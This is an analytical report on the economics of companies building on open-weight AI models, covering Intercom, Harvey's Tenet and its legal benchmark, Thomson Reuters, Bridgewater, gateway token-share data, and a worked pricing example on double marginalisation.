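Another model, Apex for Procedures, handles requests with several steps, such as checking an order against a returns policy and then issuing a refund. Intercom reports 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer hallucinations than with Claude Sonnet 5. Intercom says Sonnet 5 was the best closed model it tested for this work, but does not list the others. On Cursor's coding test in July, Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-range line, scored 61.2% at its highest setting, and Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9%. Coding scores may not predict performance in customer service, but a buyer would still want to see how Apex compares with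 Fable.

The training data come from past conversations with Fin, with identifying details removed. Intercom leaves out conversations from customers with an American health-data agreement, those whose data it hosts in the European Union or Australia, and those it has allowed to opt out. These customers can still benefit from the model, but it may fit their own questions less well. A hospital, for example, gets an agent that has learned little from other hospitals.

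### The smaller models around Apex

Apex is one of nine models in Fin. The others handle tasks such as finding and ranking relevant help pages, detecting the customer's language and deciding when to escalate to a human. Some are much smaller than a chatbot's model. The escalation model, for example, is half a second faster than a large language model doing the same job, and Intercom puts its accuracy at over 98%.

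Intercom started with this kind of narrow work when it began replacing closed models. Summarising customers' problems for the search system had been costing it $250,000 a month, and it moved the task to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Fin's page lists a 12.5% cost reduction without giving the baseline. The saving is only about $31,000 a month if the baseline is the summarising bill, but it could be much larger if the baseline is the cost of the whole conversation. Summaries are a sensible place to start in either case, because they are short, the company can compare them directly with the closed model's versions, and a slightly clumsy one seldom reaches the customer.

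Fergal Reid, who leads Intercom's AI group, attributes most of Fin's past gains to the system around the main model. This fits the two-point gap, since a company using a rented GPT-5.4 in the same system would have got nearly all of Fin's performance. Intercom nevertheless described Apex in its announcement as the largest single improvement since Fin began. Both can be true if the surrounding system improved through many small steps. A support company without good search and clear escalation rules would probably gain more from building those first, on a rented model, than from training its own.

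Decagon, one of Fin's main rivals, runs 80% of its queries on its own models, so Intercom is not the only company moving away from closed models. But the 80% figure is little evidence of quality, because Decagon could be using its own models for simple queries and closed models for the hardest ones.

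## Evidence from law, medicine and finance

It takes an experienced lawyer to notice that a takeover memo has left out a risk. Companies that train models for law, medicine or finance therefore need experts to write grading criteria or label examples, and the results are only as reliable as the experts' work. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, dropped its first specialised model and then rented models from several laboratories. It began training again in 2026, while its rental bill was growing quickly.

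### The legal model that Harvey dropped

In 2024 Harvey published BigLaw Bench, a test of legal reasoning. Harvey reported in May 2025 that, within a year, seven general models had overtaken the system it originally tested. Those models ran inside Harvey's own software, so the company could get the better results by changing only the model. Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* concludes that this forced Harvey to scrap its fine-tuned model and build agents that use several general ones.

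General models were getting better at legal reasoning without Harvey's training. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that their scores on the test rose from 60% in the GPT-4o generation to 90% in the GPT-5 generation. Harvey instead trained its new model, Tenet, to work through a client's files over many steps and produce a finished document. General models are improving at that too, so they could again make similar gains without Harvey's training.

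By March 2026 Harvey was using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, Grupen (2026) argued that this gave better results than a single supplier could and made the service more resilient. Using several suppliers did not protect Harvey from a rise in its customers' use of the service.

### Costs larger than revenue

Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). The cost of serving customers therefore rose from about 50 cents per dollar of revenue to $1.50. Use had jumped after Harvey updated its agents in March. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* put revenue at more than $350 million a year in August. At that level, a margin of minus 50% would mean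 losing $175 million a year before paying for research, sales or offices.

Harvey says its token use rose twentyfold during the year, while its direct costs per dollar of revenue tripled. Harvey must have been paying much less per token by the summer, unless its revenue grew about sevenfold. The discount for repeated text probably explains part of the difference.

Any company that charges a fixed subscription for agents can run into this problem, because each extra task adds to the model bill and brings in no extra revenue. Intercom is less exposed because it charges for each resolution.

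Harvey's margin turned positive again after the company released Tenet in August and made other changes to how it uses AI, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Harvey declined to comment on its finances. How much Tenet could have contributed to the recovery depends on how well it works and what it costs to run.

### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Most of the published evidence on Tenet comes from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 expert-written criteria, about 60 per task. According to Fireworks AI, LAB's mean score is the average share of criteria that a model meets, and its all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model meets every criterion. A report that finds only eight of ten risks therefore counts as a failure in the all-pass rate.

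The mean score and the all-pass rate can be far apart. If a model met each criterion 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 0.3% of tasks with 60 criteria (0.91^60). Real models do better because their mistakes cluster in certain tasks, but a model with a mean score above 90% can still have an all-pass rate below 15%.

The all-pass rate also magnifies small errors by the judge. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports a test in which several judge models each graded the same work three times. The best judges gave the same mark on at least 98.9% of criteria. If their inconsistencies were independent, they would still reproduce all the marks on a task with 60 criteria only about half the time. A memo that deserves a pass can therefore fail when the judge grades it again.

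Results differ even more between testers. Fireworks AI found that the untrained Kimi K2.6 passed 11 of 100 tasks. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, reports results from Artificial Analysis, which used a minimal harness and a different judge. In those tests, K2.6 passed no tasks and the untrained Kimi K3 passed 26.7%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 14.2%. In Harvey's own comparison, the same Kimi K3 weights passed 10.8%. Comparing models by all-pass rate means little unless they were tested with the same harness, judge and tasks.

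### Trials on Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1

Before Tenet, Harvey worked with training companies on several open models. In the Kimi K2.6 trial, Fireworks AI had the model attempt LAB tasks, kept the attempts that scored well, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. It then compared the fine-tuned model with other models on 100 tasks. The last column shows the cost of the run divided by the number of tasks passed.

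| Model | Tasks passed | Cost of 100 tasks | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 | $6.82 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 15 | $84 | $5.60 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | $121 | $10.08 |
| GLM 5.1, with Claude Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | $560 | $50.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 | $68.14 |

The fine-tuned model cost about an eleventh as much to run as Claude Opus 4.7 and passed one more task. This result is probably the source of a Financial Times report about a legal model that matched the leading ones at an eleventh of the cost. The figure refers to the cost of running 100 tasks, but CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of that report, describes it as the cost of training. Fine-tuning had little to do with the saving, since the original Kimi K2.6 was slightly cheaper to run than the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning may have raised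 the number of passes from 11 to 15, but a difference of four in 100 tasks could easily be chance.

In the adviser set-up, GLM 5.1 did the work and could call Claude Opus 4.7 for help, which it did 0.83 times per task on average. The six additional passes cost about $41 each, four times GLM's cost per pass on its own but still less than using Opus for everything. A company can try this set-up without training a model.

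Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) describes a June trial that used reinforcement learning to update all of GLM-5.1's weights. On 180 test tasks, the share of criteria met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, and the share of tasks that met every criterion rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, or from about 11 tasks to 23. Both versions used the same improved harness and the same judge, so the comparison is cleaner than most.

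Harvey also examined what the model had learned. After training, the model passed about 600 more of the test's roughly 10,000 criteria, on net. The untrained model sometimes failed to save its work as a finished document, and correcting this turned 185 failed criteria into passes. Another 243 became passes because the trained model gave exact figures, where the untrained model might have rounded 1.9 to 2, and 70 because it kept to the documents provided. The trained model also searched for specific passages instead of reading whole files.

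These habits would be useful in any office job, and a better general model might already have them. Performance fell slightly in a few small practice areas, which Harvey attributes to too few examples of them. Harvey's Tenet announcement mentions similar gains in detail and citations in a trial with Nvidia's Nemotron, but gives no figures for it.

### Tenet's results

Harvey announced Tenet on 20 August as a research preview. Tenet is the version of Kimi K3 described earlier, trained with LoRA on about 1,750 rubric-graded tasks, without customer data. According to The Next Web, Harvey's own lawyers and others hired through outside companies invented the disputes and case files for the tasks.

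The table combines scores from Fireworks AI and Harvey.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, all-pass rate | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, all-pass rate | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions in law and finance | 36.0% | 36.8% |

Tenet costs $5.92 per LAB task, and its base model, Kimi K3, costs $5.62. Dividing these costs by the all-pass rates gives about $30 per passed task for Tenet and $52 for Kimi K3. Training therefore raised the cost per task slightly but cut the cost per passed task by about 42%, because Tenet passes more tasks.

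Even so, Tenet failed four tasks in five. The $30 also leaves out the cost of checking which tasks passed, and in practice a lawyer has to read all of them. The larger saving probably comes from having fewer drafts to correct. If a flawed draft takes an hour to fix and the hour costs $300 (an invented figure), a failure rate 8.9 percentage points lower saves $26.70 per task, while the model costs 30 cents more.

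The size of the LAB gain is uncertain because the two scores come from different testers. Harvey ran Tenet in the public harness with an added tool for finishing a task. It took the base model's score from Vals, a testing company that uses its own infrastructure and slightly different instructions for the judge. Vals considers its changes immaterial, and Harvey finds that Vals's scores track those from its own method fairly closely. Still, Kimi K3 scored seven points higher in Artificial Analysis's run than Tenet did in Harvey's, so changes in the set-up can affect scores as much as two months of training.

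The same problem affects APEX Agents. Tenet ran in Harvey's harness, where the untrained Kimi K3 scores 67.5%. Training therefore accounts for 6.5 points of the apparent 15-point gain, and the harness accounts for the rest. On LAB Contracts, the gain equals one task out of 50. Redline Bench is better evidence, because Tenet gained 6.2 points in its standard harness without having trained on the test. The PRBench difference is too small to be significant.

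Overall, Tenet seems to be a moderately better legal agent than Kimi K3. Harvey ranks Tenet first on LAB Contracts and second on LAB among the models it compared.

### How much of the recovery came from Tenet

Harvey had to cut its direct costs by a third, from $1.50 to $1.00 per dollar of revenue, to raise its margin from minus 50% to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $9.54 per LAB task in the Fireworks AI trial. Tenet cost $5.92 per task, which is 38% less. If all of Harvey's direct costs had been for models like Opus, it would have had to move nearly nine-tenths of that spending to Tenet to reach a zero margin. This calculation is rough because the two prices come from different runs.

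A shift that large is unlikely within a month of a research preview. When Harvey announced Tenet, it said its next step was to bring the research into production, and that it needed more computing power to do so. Constantin reports that Anthropic has reminded investors that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. The "other changes" therefore probably had most of the effect. They could have included sending easy tasks to cheaper models, reusing more cached text or charging customers more, but Harvey has not described them.

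Gross margin also only partly shows whether training was worth its cost. Companies usually record training as a research expense, which gross margin excludes, so the margin can improve even if total spending does not fall.

### Harvey's narrower models

Harvey's stronger results on cost come from models that do one job. In a review table, a lawyer puts the same questions to up to 10,000 documents, and the model fills in a cell with each answer. Harvey's tuned GLM-5.2 does this at about a tenth of the cost of the strongest alternatives, and also scored 3.6 points higher on answers and 12.1 points higher on citations. It learned to leave a question unanswered when it did not apply to the document. The task suits a specialised model because every cell has the same form and a lawyer can check the cited passage.

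A second model searches a law firm's past work. An untrained model rereads the same files for every query, so Harvey and a company called Engram had a small Qwen model study them in advance. It explored about 100 million tokens of synthetic client files, wrote 1 million tokens of notes, and trained on the material. It then scored 190.8 criteria points per 100,000 tokens, against 129.3 for the best closed configuration and 37.2 for untrained models of its size. That is only about 1.5 times the closed model's score, so most of the 90% saving per query must come from the small model's lower price per token.

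This design could be awkward in a real firm because new files arrive every day and the model would need repeated training on them. Firms also have to keep some clients' information away from lawyers who work for other clients. A search tool can hide a folder from a user, but information already in the model's weights is harder to hide. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) reports that Harvey is running pilots with firms that want models trained on their own methods.

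On the company takeovers described earlier, no standard set-up met more than 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 scored about two percentage points above that when it could delegate reading to sub-agents, and training added another 14 points. Its reports still missed about two criteria in five, so a lawyer would need to spend a lot of time on them.

### Thomson Reuters's own model

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a large legal database, and sells an AI assistant called CoCounsel. Four days after Tenet, the company launched a model named Thomson, trained on its own legal, tax and news material. Thomson Reuters (2026) puts the investment at $40 million and says it has used less than 10% of its content so far.

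In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues give unusually full figures. The larger version of their model started from Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Training it took about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips and cost less than $450,000, or about $5 per chip-hour. A team of at most 36 engineers and scientists took three months, counting from its first experiments with Qwen 3.5.

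The final run therefore accounted for only about 1% of the $40 million. If the model saves 60 cents per task and is used for six months, the earlier break-even formula gives 125,000 tasks a month to recover the cost of the final run and 11 million to recover the whole investment. Most of the money went into research and software that Thomson Reuters can reuse, so the cost of the next version should be closer to that of the final run. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that the company already has experience changing its base model, having done so about half a dozen times in two years.

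Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with its base model and other general models. The scores below are percentages. The LAB row presumably shows the share of criteria met, since all-pass rates are far lower.

| Test | Qwen 3.5 (base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.8 |
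| All legal tests, average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 66.8 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 33.5 | 82.8 |

Thomson gained 15 points on LAB, but that only brought it level with GLM-5.2, an open model that Thomson Reuters had not trained. A company could have got nearly the same legal scores by switching to GLM-5.2. Thomson may still be cheaper to run because it uses few weights per token, and Thomson Reuters could apply its method to a stronger base model.

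Some of the gains also had little to do with legal content. Before training the model on its own material, the company adjusted the model's values and behaviour, using about 0.1% as much computing as the main training. That step alone raised the score on long documents from 53.0% to 74.6% and political neutrality from 51.5% to 85.3%. The gain in neutrality may matter to lawyers and journalists who are wary of a Chinese base model. But the step also lowered the LAB score to 56.3%, and the later stages had to recover it.

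Thomson Reuters also ran a blind comparison in which experts rated more than 3,000 conversations. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson in 57% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33%. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases and news, while its rivals could search only the web. The experiment shows that the product is good, but not how much of its advantage comes from the model rather than the content it could search. LawNext reports that in another test, Thomson did not lead when every model had only the web, but beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 when all had the company's content. In the row for legal research reports, where every model had the same tools, three models scored higher than Thomson.

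Thomson Reuters has been cautious about where it uses its model, Thomson. The model was to become the default for Tabular Analysis in CoCounsel, a feature much like Harvey's review table, though customers' administrators could choose another model. CoCounsel continues to use other companies' models elsewhere. Harvey and Thomson Reuters started from different base models and have very different amounts of legal material, yet both found that a specialised model was well suited to filling in tables.

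### Abridge's clinical model

Abridge makes software that listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and writes the medical notes and orders. In June 2026 it announced that it was working with Nvidia on a model for clinical conversations (Abridge, 2026). The base model is from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and the companies plan to train it at every stage on data with patients' identities removed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nvidia, Abridge collaborate to develop healthcare-specific AI model*. Because Nvidia has released much of Nemotron's original training data, Abridge can mix general text with clinical text to reduce the risk that the model loses other skills.

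Particle.news' *Abridge Partners With Nvidia and Eli Lilly to Build Clinical‑Conversation AI* reported at the time that the model should come into use later in 2026, and Constantin described Abridge as still building it in September. Fortune (2026) reports that Abridge has raised about $830 million and that Nvidia's venture arm is an investor. Abridge's choice of Nemotron is weak evidence that Nemotron is the best base for medicine, because Nvidia is also Abridge's supplier, partner and part-owner.

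The announcement gave no accuracy or cost figures, so the project shows that a well-funded medical company expects specialised training to be worthwhile, but there is not yet evidence that it is. A useful test would count how often doctors sign a note unchanged and how often a note contains a dangerous mistake. If the model's notes became more fluent, doctors could read them less carefully and sign more of them unchanged, even as dangerous mistakes became more common.

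### Bridgewater's document filter

The Financial Times report that CMS summarised also described a hedge fund that cut errors by almost 30% at a fourteenth of the cost of leading models. The fund is Bridgewater Associates, and the figures come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which Bridgewater's researchers wrote in June 2026. They trained an open Qwen model with 235 billion weights for six small tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor or finding where the boilerplate in an email begins.

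The trained model was right 84.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.2% for the best closed model, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT-5.5. Its error rate was 15.3% rather than 21.8%, which is the reported reduction of 29.8%, and each task cost 13.8 times less. Of the two, only the trained model passed the 80% level at which Bridgewater's investors had said they would trust such a system in their daily work.

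Clearer instructions had already produced much of the improvement in accuracy. Closed models given only a bare description of each task were right about half the time. Experts then wrote better instructions and, for news articles, replaced a yes-or-no question with three labels, including one for stories that were relevant but uninteresting. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s at almost no cost. Automatic tools for improving the instructions did not raise it further, which fits the researchers' view that investors cannot put all of their judgement into words.

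Standard GRPO training raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, which left it cheaper but still less accurate than the best closed model. It overtook the closed model only after the researchers changed the training method. One change was to draw each training batch from a single task and rotate through the tasks. Without that change, the final version would have reached only 72.2%.

The labels needed as much attention. Bridgewater first bought them from vendors whose workers were not experts, and many of the labels were wrong. Its researchers trained a model on these labels, looked for examples where the model's answer still differed from the label, and sent only those to investors to check. This saves expert time, but it can miss mistakes that the labellers made consistently, because the model will learn them too.

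The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison is not independent, since both companies have something to sell. The test also measures agreement with Bridgewater's investors. The Qwen model was trained on labelled examples, while the closed models had to infer the investors' judgement from instructions. The comparison is fair for Bridgewater, which wants that judgement, but it does not show that Qwen understands finance better than GPT-5.5. Fine-tuning a closed model on the same labels would have shown how much of the gain came from the labels and how much depended on having the weights.

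## How many companies build on open models

Harvey, Cursor and Intercom have published more about their models than most companies do, so they are poor evidence of how common such models are. The wider figures seem to contradict one another, partly because some count tokens and others count dollars, developers or companies. Open-weight models process most of the text on two popular services that provide access to AI models, yet they account for a small part of spending. In August 2026, an executive at the consulting firm PwC saw no large-scale use of them among clients. The wider figures also provide very little information about fine-tuning.

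### Token counts from two gateways

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway, a service that passes an application's requests to whichever model its developer chooses. The gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. Gillin reports that open models processed 7% of those tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. In October, heise online (2026) reported that their share had passed 70%.

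The table shows open models' share of tokens and spending. The figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
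| August | 56% | 14% |

Vercel counts only the tokens that four developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) process on their own servers. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, as well as Moonshot's Kimi models when they run on another company's servers, so the true share is probably higher.

DeepSeek accounts for much of the growth. Its share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Most of the switching was in consumer products such as personal assistants. A few busy apps could cause a swing of that size, so a jump in token share does not necessarily mean that many more companies have adopted open models.

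Use of closed models also grew in July, so open models' larger share does not mean that customers are leaving closed ones. The gateway's total volume grew by 59%. Combined with the shares in the table, this implies that open models' tokens roughly doubled and closed models' tokens rose by about 43%. Spending on closed models rose by about 30%.

Open models also account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter, the gateway that Stripe bought. Inside Retail puts their share at 65% in June, and Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* found 69% in a snapshot from around the same time. In August, eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models had open weights, and Mozilla notes that Chinese developers built seven of those eight.

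### Why 56% of tokens is 14% of spending

Suppose a gateway's customers send 56 million tokens a day to an open model at $1 per million and 44 million to a closed model at $10 per million. They pay $56 for the open model and $440 for the closed one, so the open model gets 56% of the tokens but only 11% of the spending ($56 ÷ $496). With a tenfold difference in price, the open model would need 91% of the tokens to get half the spending.

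Vaughan-Nichols calculates from Vercel's August figures that closed models cost about 7.8 times as much per token as open models, which puts open models at 14% of spending. If that ratio still held when open models passed 70% of tokens, their share of spending would have been about 23%.

Customers also use open and closed models for different work. In coding, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek's models processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, but Anthropic's accounted for more than 80% of the spending. Two new open models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, accounted for nearly all of the rise in open models' share of spending that month. They cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Vercel considers them the first open models to take a meaningful share of work from closed models.

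*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price of a token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August. The fall probably came mostly from the shift towards open models rather than from price cuts. If open and closed tokens had each kept their average July price, that shift alone would have lowered the overall average by about 24%.

Vercel's spending figures are estimates, because it values every request at the model developer's list price. A customer with a large discount from Anthropic or OpenAI pays less than Vercel assumes, so closed models' share of actual spending could be somewhat lower.

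### Who uses a gateway

Companies that use a gateway have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. On Vercel's, it takes one line of code. Of the teams that processed more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months. These figures do not include companies that buy directly from OpenAI under a yearly contract.

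Even among Vercel's customers, the share of large companies using open models is smaller than those models' share of tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that about one in eight enterprise customers ran an open model in production in June. That count includes all open models, regardless of who hosts them.

Gateways are also a small part of the market. The investment firm a16z puts OpenAI's own service at 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, or about 270 trillion that month, several times what Vercel's gateway handles. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter had just under 1% of the market in 2025. However, gateway data exclude open models that companies run on their own chips or rent directly from a host such as Fireworks, so they don't necessarily overstate the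 use of open models.

### What developers report

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers in 2026 and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% only open models and 21% only closed ones. These groups add up to 100%, so the percentages exclude developers who use neither. The survey counts an experiment on a laptop the same as a product with a million users, which is one reason its figure for open models is so much higher than their share of spending.

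Open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames the tools for deploying open models rather than the models' abilities or companies' budgets, because closed models reach production more often in larger companies but open ones do not. Only 17% of developers complained that open models performed poorly. More named security, privacy or compliance (26%), or the problems with infrastructure costs, upkeep and deployment described earlier.

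The developers who had given up on open models stood out for complaining about operating them, not about cost. A hosting company can largely solve these operating problems, at least for models that its customers have not modified.

### AT&T and other large companies

The telecommunications company AT&T has adopted open models more extensively than most large firms that have described their use. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that open models made up 20% of AT&T's AI use in May and have since reached 40%. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) gives the same 40% as a share of employees' queries and reports a target of 60% to 70% in the coming years.

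AT&T uses a program called a router to judge how hard each query is and send the easier ones to cheaper models. An AT&T vice president said this had cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%. It is unclear how AT&T measured quality. The open models it uses include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In August it was assessing the risks of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, which were behind most of the growth on Vercel's gateway, but was not using them.

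AT&T wants to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat. If it raises open models' share of its queries from 40% to between 60% and 70%, its total queries can grow by 50% to 100% while the number it sends to those two companies stays the same. They would keep their current revenue from AT&T's employees, and all of the growth would go to open models.

*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found most companies at an earlier stage. Scott Likens, PwC's global chief AI engineer, said open models were one of the top three subjects clients raised, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point". The software companies SmartBear and Tanium were testing them. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, was exploring some but still relied mostly on models from Anthropic and Amazon. In July, Fortune (2026) also described Airbnb and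 Siemens as experimenting with Chinese models.

Among Ramp customers that spent money on AI, 6.1% paid a model-serving platform in July, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers pay for. Model-serving platforms give companies access to open models. The measure counts companies rather than tokens, so heavy and light users count equally. It probably misses companies that get open models through a large cloud provider, because the charge would be part of a bigger bill. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, described the growth in spending on open models to Kulp as "marginal but meaningful", with jumps whenever a new Chinese model attracts attention.

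The biggest spenders appear to have begun to economise. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* cites Ramp data showing that AI spending fell by 10% in August among the top 1% of businesses. The newsletter guesses that these companies were paying less per token rather than using fewer tokens. Open models may explain part of the fall, but cheaper closed models and spending limits would have the same effect.

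### The savings that customers passed up in 2025

Surprisingly few customers used open models a year earlier. Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and accounted for over 95% of the revenue, even though they cost six times as much as open models on average and scored only about 10% higher on major tests. Open models usually caught up within three to six months.

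Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which a customer paid for a closed model although an open one cost less and scored higher. They calculated that if all of these customers switched to the better open model, average prices would fall by more than 70% and OpenRouter's customers would save between $104 million and $146 million in 2025. They applied the typical saving to an estimated total market of $35.1 billion to get their main figure, $24.8 billion in forgone savings. Other estimates of the market's size and of the share saved gave results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

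The study suggests several reasons why customers stayed with closed models, including switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but it could not separate their effects. Some of the savings may not have been real. Open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some that scored better may have been worse at the customer's own work. Token prices also exclude the cost of failures, which made the open model more expensive in the earlier refund example. The $24.8 billion figure also depends on the assumption that the other 99% of the market chooses models much as OpenRouter's customers do.

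Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about a fifth to about two-thirds by June 2026. Switching models on OpenRouter was already easy in 2025, so easier switching probably explains little of the change. Better open models and larger bills are more likely causes. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens went to models that had not been available there six months earlier.

Spending has changed much less. Closed models still accounted for 86% of it on Vercel's gateway in August. Many teams there adjust their mix of models every month, so habit is an unlikely explanation. Many of them have probably compared the alternatives and decided that a closed model is worth several times the price for some of their work. If so, the remaining savings are smaller than the price difference suggests.

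### Few figures on fine-tuning

The gateway figures mostly describe models used as their developers released them. Vercel's token share counts only models on the developers' own servers, so it would not include a version of Kimi that a company fine-tuned and ran through Fireworks. Nagle and Yue also left fine-tuned models out of their study.

Gateway customers change models too often to train any one of them much. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. By comparison, Harvey took two months just to train Tenet.

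In Mozilla's survey, 18% of developers named fine-tuning or customising open models as a challenge. This suggests a fair amount of interest in tuning, but it does not measure how many companies have put a tuned model into production.

A rough guess based on Ramp's 6.1% is that at most a few percent of its AI-buying customers fine-tune open models. Companies that do so usually need a platform to train or run the model, and many of the companies that pay for such platforms probably use models as released. The share could be higher if many customers fine-tune through large cloud providers or on their own chips.

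The share must be much higher among companies that sell agents, and a few of these companies can account for a lot of use. Intercom's Fin was handling about 2.74 million conversations a week in March. If each used as many tokens as the kettle refund, Fin would process about 740 billion tokens a month. iTiger's *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports that AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, or about 1.4 trillion a month.

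More companies are now considering training. Iz Beltagy, of the research institute Ai2, told Kulp that open models become an obvious option once a company has steady traffic, data from its users and a need to control costs. Ramp itself, which raised $750 million in June, is thinking about training a model for the first time. Its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said training "made absolutely no sense a year ago" but was starting to make much more sense, according to Constantin.

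## How open models change bargaining between model providers and application companies

Customers still spend most of their money on closed models, so most companies that sell agents have to agree on terms with a closed provider. An open model that can do the same work may help a company get better terms even if it never uses that model.

### The supplier's position

An application company that rents its main model depends on a firm that sets the price, can end the contract and can start selling a competing product. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A supplier may also own part of a customer. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal AI company, which gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey better than its competitors.

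Competition among these suppliers limits what each can charge. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that, without frictions, competing providers would cut their prices until none gained from serving a customer. In practice, a provider may be short of chips and unable to take on a large new customer cheaply, and moving an agent to another model takes work.

### Double marginalisation

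Suppose one provider sells a model to one application company, which sells finished tasks to customers. When each firm adds its own profit margin, customers pay more than they would if a single firm did both jobs, and the two firms together earn less. Economists call this double marginalisation.

In this invented example, customers buy Q thousand tasks a month at a price of P dollars each, where

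Q = 100 − P

Running the model costs the provider $10 per task, and the application company's only cost is the provider's fee. If the provider charges w dollars per task and the application company charges its customers P dollars, the application company earns (P − w)(100 − P) thousand dollars. It earns the most by setting P = (100 + w)/2, halfway between w and 100, and then sells (100 − w)/2 thousand tasks. The provider therefore earns (w − 10)(100 − w)/2 thousand dollars, which is highest at w = 55. Customers pay $77.50 per task and buy 22,500 tasks.

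Now suppose the application company can run an equally good open model for $20 per task. The provider can then charge no more than $20, and at that price the application company charges $60 and sells 40,000 tasks. The table also shows the results if the two firms merge, or if many identical application companies compete. Customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid. Profits and gains are in thousands of dollars a month.

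| Situation | Model price | Customer price | Tasks (thousands) | Provider's profit | Application companies' profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application company | $55 | $77.50 | 22.5 | 1,013 | 506 | 253 |
| Provider and application company merge | – | $55 | 45 | 2,025 (combined) | – | 1,013 |
| Many application companies | $55 | $55 | 45 | 2,025 | 0 | 1,013 |
| Open model, one application company | $20 | $60 | 40 | 400 | 1,600 | 800 |
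| Open model, many application companies | $20 | $20 | 80 | 800 | 0 | 3,200 |

The open model more than triples a single application company's profit, but if many companies can use it, they compete the price down to $20 and customers get the gain. The provider does better in that case than when it faces one application company with the same open alternative, because it sells twice as many tasks. So a provider that has to accept a low price benefits from having many application companies compete with each other.

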